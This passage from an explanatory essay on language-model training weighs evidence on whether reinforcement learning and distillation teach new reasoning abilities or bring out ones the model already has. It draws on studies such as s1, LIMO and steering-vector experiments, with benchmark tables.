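Ordinary RL didn't help, because every attempt failed and there was no success to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. At a success rate of 0.1%, a step that samples 768 programs includes about one that works, which gives the update something to reinforce. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the model ended up solving the whole family of problems.

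The model probably had some of what it needed already, such as an idea of how simple machines read symbols. But raising a success rate from almost nothing to nearly 100% is hard to describe as bringing out an existing ability. The improvement also depended on a person designing the partial credit.

The new skills carried over to some unfamiliar problems. In a separate set of tasks, models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. After RL, they could solve harder versions of the problems they had practised and combine skills learned separately, such as simulating rotating balls and rotating containers. They did much worse when a problem needed an unconventional approach, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball's path repeat.

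On ordinary maths, RL seems to do much less to help models find new solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with many tries. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version in 128 tries. In one RL training run, the score on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

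Lucky guesses can inflate results like these, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. They conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

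The two studies are compatible. Pre-training text is full of maths, so RL had many existing skills to sharpen, but it contained nothing in the invented syntax. Sun and colleagues also find that RL mostly sharpens existing skills on easier problems or with weaker training set-ups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that RL can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a planned curriculum. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 tries doesn't have a capability in the strict sense, so RL that makes the answer reliable has added something, even if the solution itself isn't new.

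Processes other than RL also matter. When Zhou and Rodolà trained one adapter on two tasks together, it found hidden words far more often than any merge of adapters trained on each task separately.

### Discovery and transmission

Much of the disagreement disappears if discovering a solution is separated from passing it on. When DeepSeek ran RL on a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model, the result performed well below a copy of the same base model trained on text that R1 had generated. R1's RL was expensive, but it had to happen only once, and any developer could then train on R1's text.

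Other experiments show the same pattern. Tang and Yang's student models learned from their teacher to solve branching problems that they had almost never solved before. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight student of R1 solved more problems than its base model however many tries each was given, unlike the RL version of the same model. They take this as evidence that a teacher can supply ways of reasoning that RL did not find. This evidence comes from one student, however, which learned from a far larger teacher.

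So an ability can come from the training process in the first model that has it, and from data in every model after that. Betker's claim fits the later models much better than the first one. He could reply that the answers a model writes during RL are also a dataset, but that dataset didn't exist before training began, and the rewards determined what went into it.

The Manufactoria puzzles offer a direct test. Sun and colleagues' trained model could write solutions to several hundred of them, and an untouched copy of the original model could be fine-tuned on those solutions. If the copy then solved new puzzles in the same family, the long search would have been necessary only once. The same test could be applied to the two-task adapter by training a new copy on its answers. Merging separate adapters failed to reproduce its ability, but that doesn't show whether training on its answers would.

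Bao and colleagues found that an ability weakens slightly when passed along a chain of students. A teacher also can't pass on what its outputs never reveal, as the students of the models that had suppressed their Korean showed.

### Whether distillation only elicits

The most serious objection to this account is that the student may already have been able to solve the problems before distillation. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known support for this objection in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in maths, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, then picked 1,000 that covered 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

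| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With extra thinking time | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

To add thinking time, a program stopped the model from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. Without this trick, training on the 1,000 traces closed about 70% of the gap to Gemini, which scored 60.0 on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already given the model the ability to reason, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the result reveals that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights".

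Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, so the model can't have gained mainly by memorising correct solutions. Training on all 59,000 traces gave an AIME score of 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than training on the 1,000. But the choice of examples mattered, because training on a random 1,000 gave only 36.7%.

LIMO's 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions, and Ye and colleagues chose solutions with clear steps and frequent checks. Fine-tuning on them raised a Qwen2.5 model's score from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, and from 27.3% to 75.4% on a Chinese maths competition, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. The model must have learned both the maths and the language in pre-training. The two papers tested the same model on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning and got 16.5% and 26.7%, so starting scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test.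 The improvements are larger than that difference, but their exact size is uncertain.

Training on the same 817 problems raised Qwen2.5's AIME score by about 40 points. The older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% after the same training, so it gained at most 10 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that a few examples are enough only when pre-training has already supplied the knowledge. The smallest Qwen2.5 students needed far more examples than the largest, which supports this.

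Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for reasoning steps inside the base models. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a steering vector that would push the base model to write that kind of sentence.

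They then had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, a program identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector to the base model's activations. If the base model then did nearly as well as the reasoning model, it must already have been able to carry out the steps, and training had mostly taught the reasoning model when to use them.

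The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 32B and two reasoning models made from it.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.5 | 61.1 |
| Trained with RL | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Base model steered by the RL model | 95.5 | 81.8 |
| Distilled from R1 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Base model steered by the distilled model | 78.4 | 66.4 |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the improvement in four RL models and about 11% in four models distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. Steering recovered almost nothing in the two smallest distilled models and more in the larger ones, which suggests that larger base models could already perform more of the teacher's steps.

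This is the best direct evidence against the view that distillation only elicits existing abilities, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may capture distilled reasoning poorly. R1's students copy its long, self-questioning style, and a few vectors might not reproduce that style even if the base model could already perform every step. The base model also seems to have performed below its best, since Fan and colleagues measured a smaller Qwen2.5 model at 87.8% on GSM8K. Some of the gain from steering may therefore have come from fixing ordinary prompting problems.

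The result needn't conflict with s1, because R1's students trained on 800,000 examples, which could install habits more fully than s1's 1,000 could. Running the steering test on the s1 model would help settle this. In the same paper, Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA update, recovered 73–90% of a reasoning model's performance. That is easier to explain if the base model already had most of the ability.

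How much distillation adds therefore depends on the student. A large, well-trained model seems to need mainly examples of how to use what it knows, while a weaker one also has to learn some of the steps or knowledge.

### Why a teacher can teach more than raw data

Elicitation can't explain why a teacher also helps a student that is learning a subject from the beginning. *What Makes a Strong Model* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account using linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

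Some features vary strongly across the data and others only weakly, and training learns the strong ones first. Suppose that the strength of a model's k-th feature is about k^(−α). A stronger model has a smaller α, so its features fade more slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

features learned from N examples ≈ N^(1/α)

With a million examples, a teacher with α = 2 learns roughly 1,000 features and a student with α = 4 learns roughly 32. In the simplest version of the theory, the remaining error is about one divided by the number of features learned, so it is about 0.001 for the teacher and 0.03 for the student.

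The student does better if the teacher labels new examples for it. It still learns weak features slowly, but it no longer runs out of labelled data. With enough teacher-labelled examples, its error falls to about the teacher's, roughly 32 times lower than it could reach on its own. The teacher's labels also contain less noise than real data, in which any part of the answer the student can't represent acts like random error and disrupts its training.

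Distillation reduces the need for real data, but not for computation. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the student trained on either 2,000 real examples or 500,000 examples labelled by the teacher.

The theory also explains a limit on distillation. Suppose the right answer is 3 × feature A + 2 × feature B, and the teacher can't detect feature B. A student that can detect both would still learn only 3 × feature A from the teacher's labels, however many it was trained on. This resembles Busbridge and colleagues' finding that ordinary training overtakes distillation when there is enough real text.

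A student can also do better than a weak teacher. If a task depends on only a few strong features, the teacher's errors are spread over many weak ones. A student that stops training early learns the strong features before it copies most of the errors. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that their larger students often did best before the end of training.

The theory assumes fixed features, but language models learn their own. Wu and colleagues argue that linear models approximate fine-tuning reasonably well, but their tests on real data used image models that estimated people's ages from photographs. The theory is only suggestive as an explanation of how R1 taught its students, but it does show how the three answers can fit together. Two models with the same data learn different amounts because their features differ, and the stronger model can then turn its advantage into data that the weaker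 one can use.

### Controls that separate the answers

Most comparisons between models change the data, the architecture and the training at once. The controls below change only one of them, or nearly so. The comparison between teacher text and human text is the least developed. Ye and colleagues gathered several solutions to each of 500 problems, from people and from models, and sorted them into five levels of quality. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst. But the sorting ignored who wrote each solution, so the study can't show whether training on a model's text works better than training on the text of an equally careful person.

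| Control | What it isolates | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new architecture | The effect of the network's design | Abnar and colleagues' networks were within a point of each other on ordinary digits and 61 points apart on shifted ones |
| Same architecture, new pre-training data | The effect of what a model learned before fine-tuning | The same 817 examples took one Qwen model to 57.1% on AIME and an older one to 10.0%, as Ye and colleagues found |
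| Same architecture, new seed | What depends on the random start and the sample of data | Lu and Liu's student gained about 0.6 points from a teacher that differed only in its seed |
| Fresh student with random weights | What the teacher's outputs carry without the student's earlier knowledge | In Lee and colleagues' test, the fresh student had no hidden Korean, while a student that started as a bilingual model kept most of its own |
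| Teacher text against human text | Whether a model's text teaches more than equally good human text | No clean result, though the quality of the solutions clearly matters |
| Merge against joint training | What a model gains by learning several tasks together | Zhou and Rodolà's joint adapter found 23.7% of the secret words, and the best merge 12.6% |
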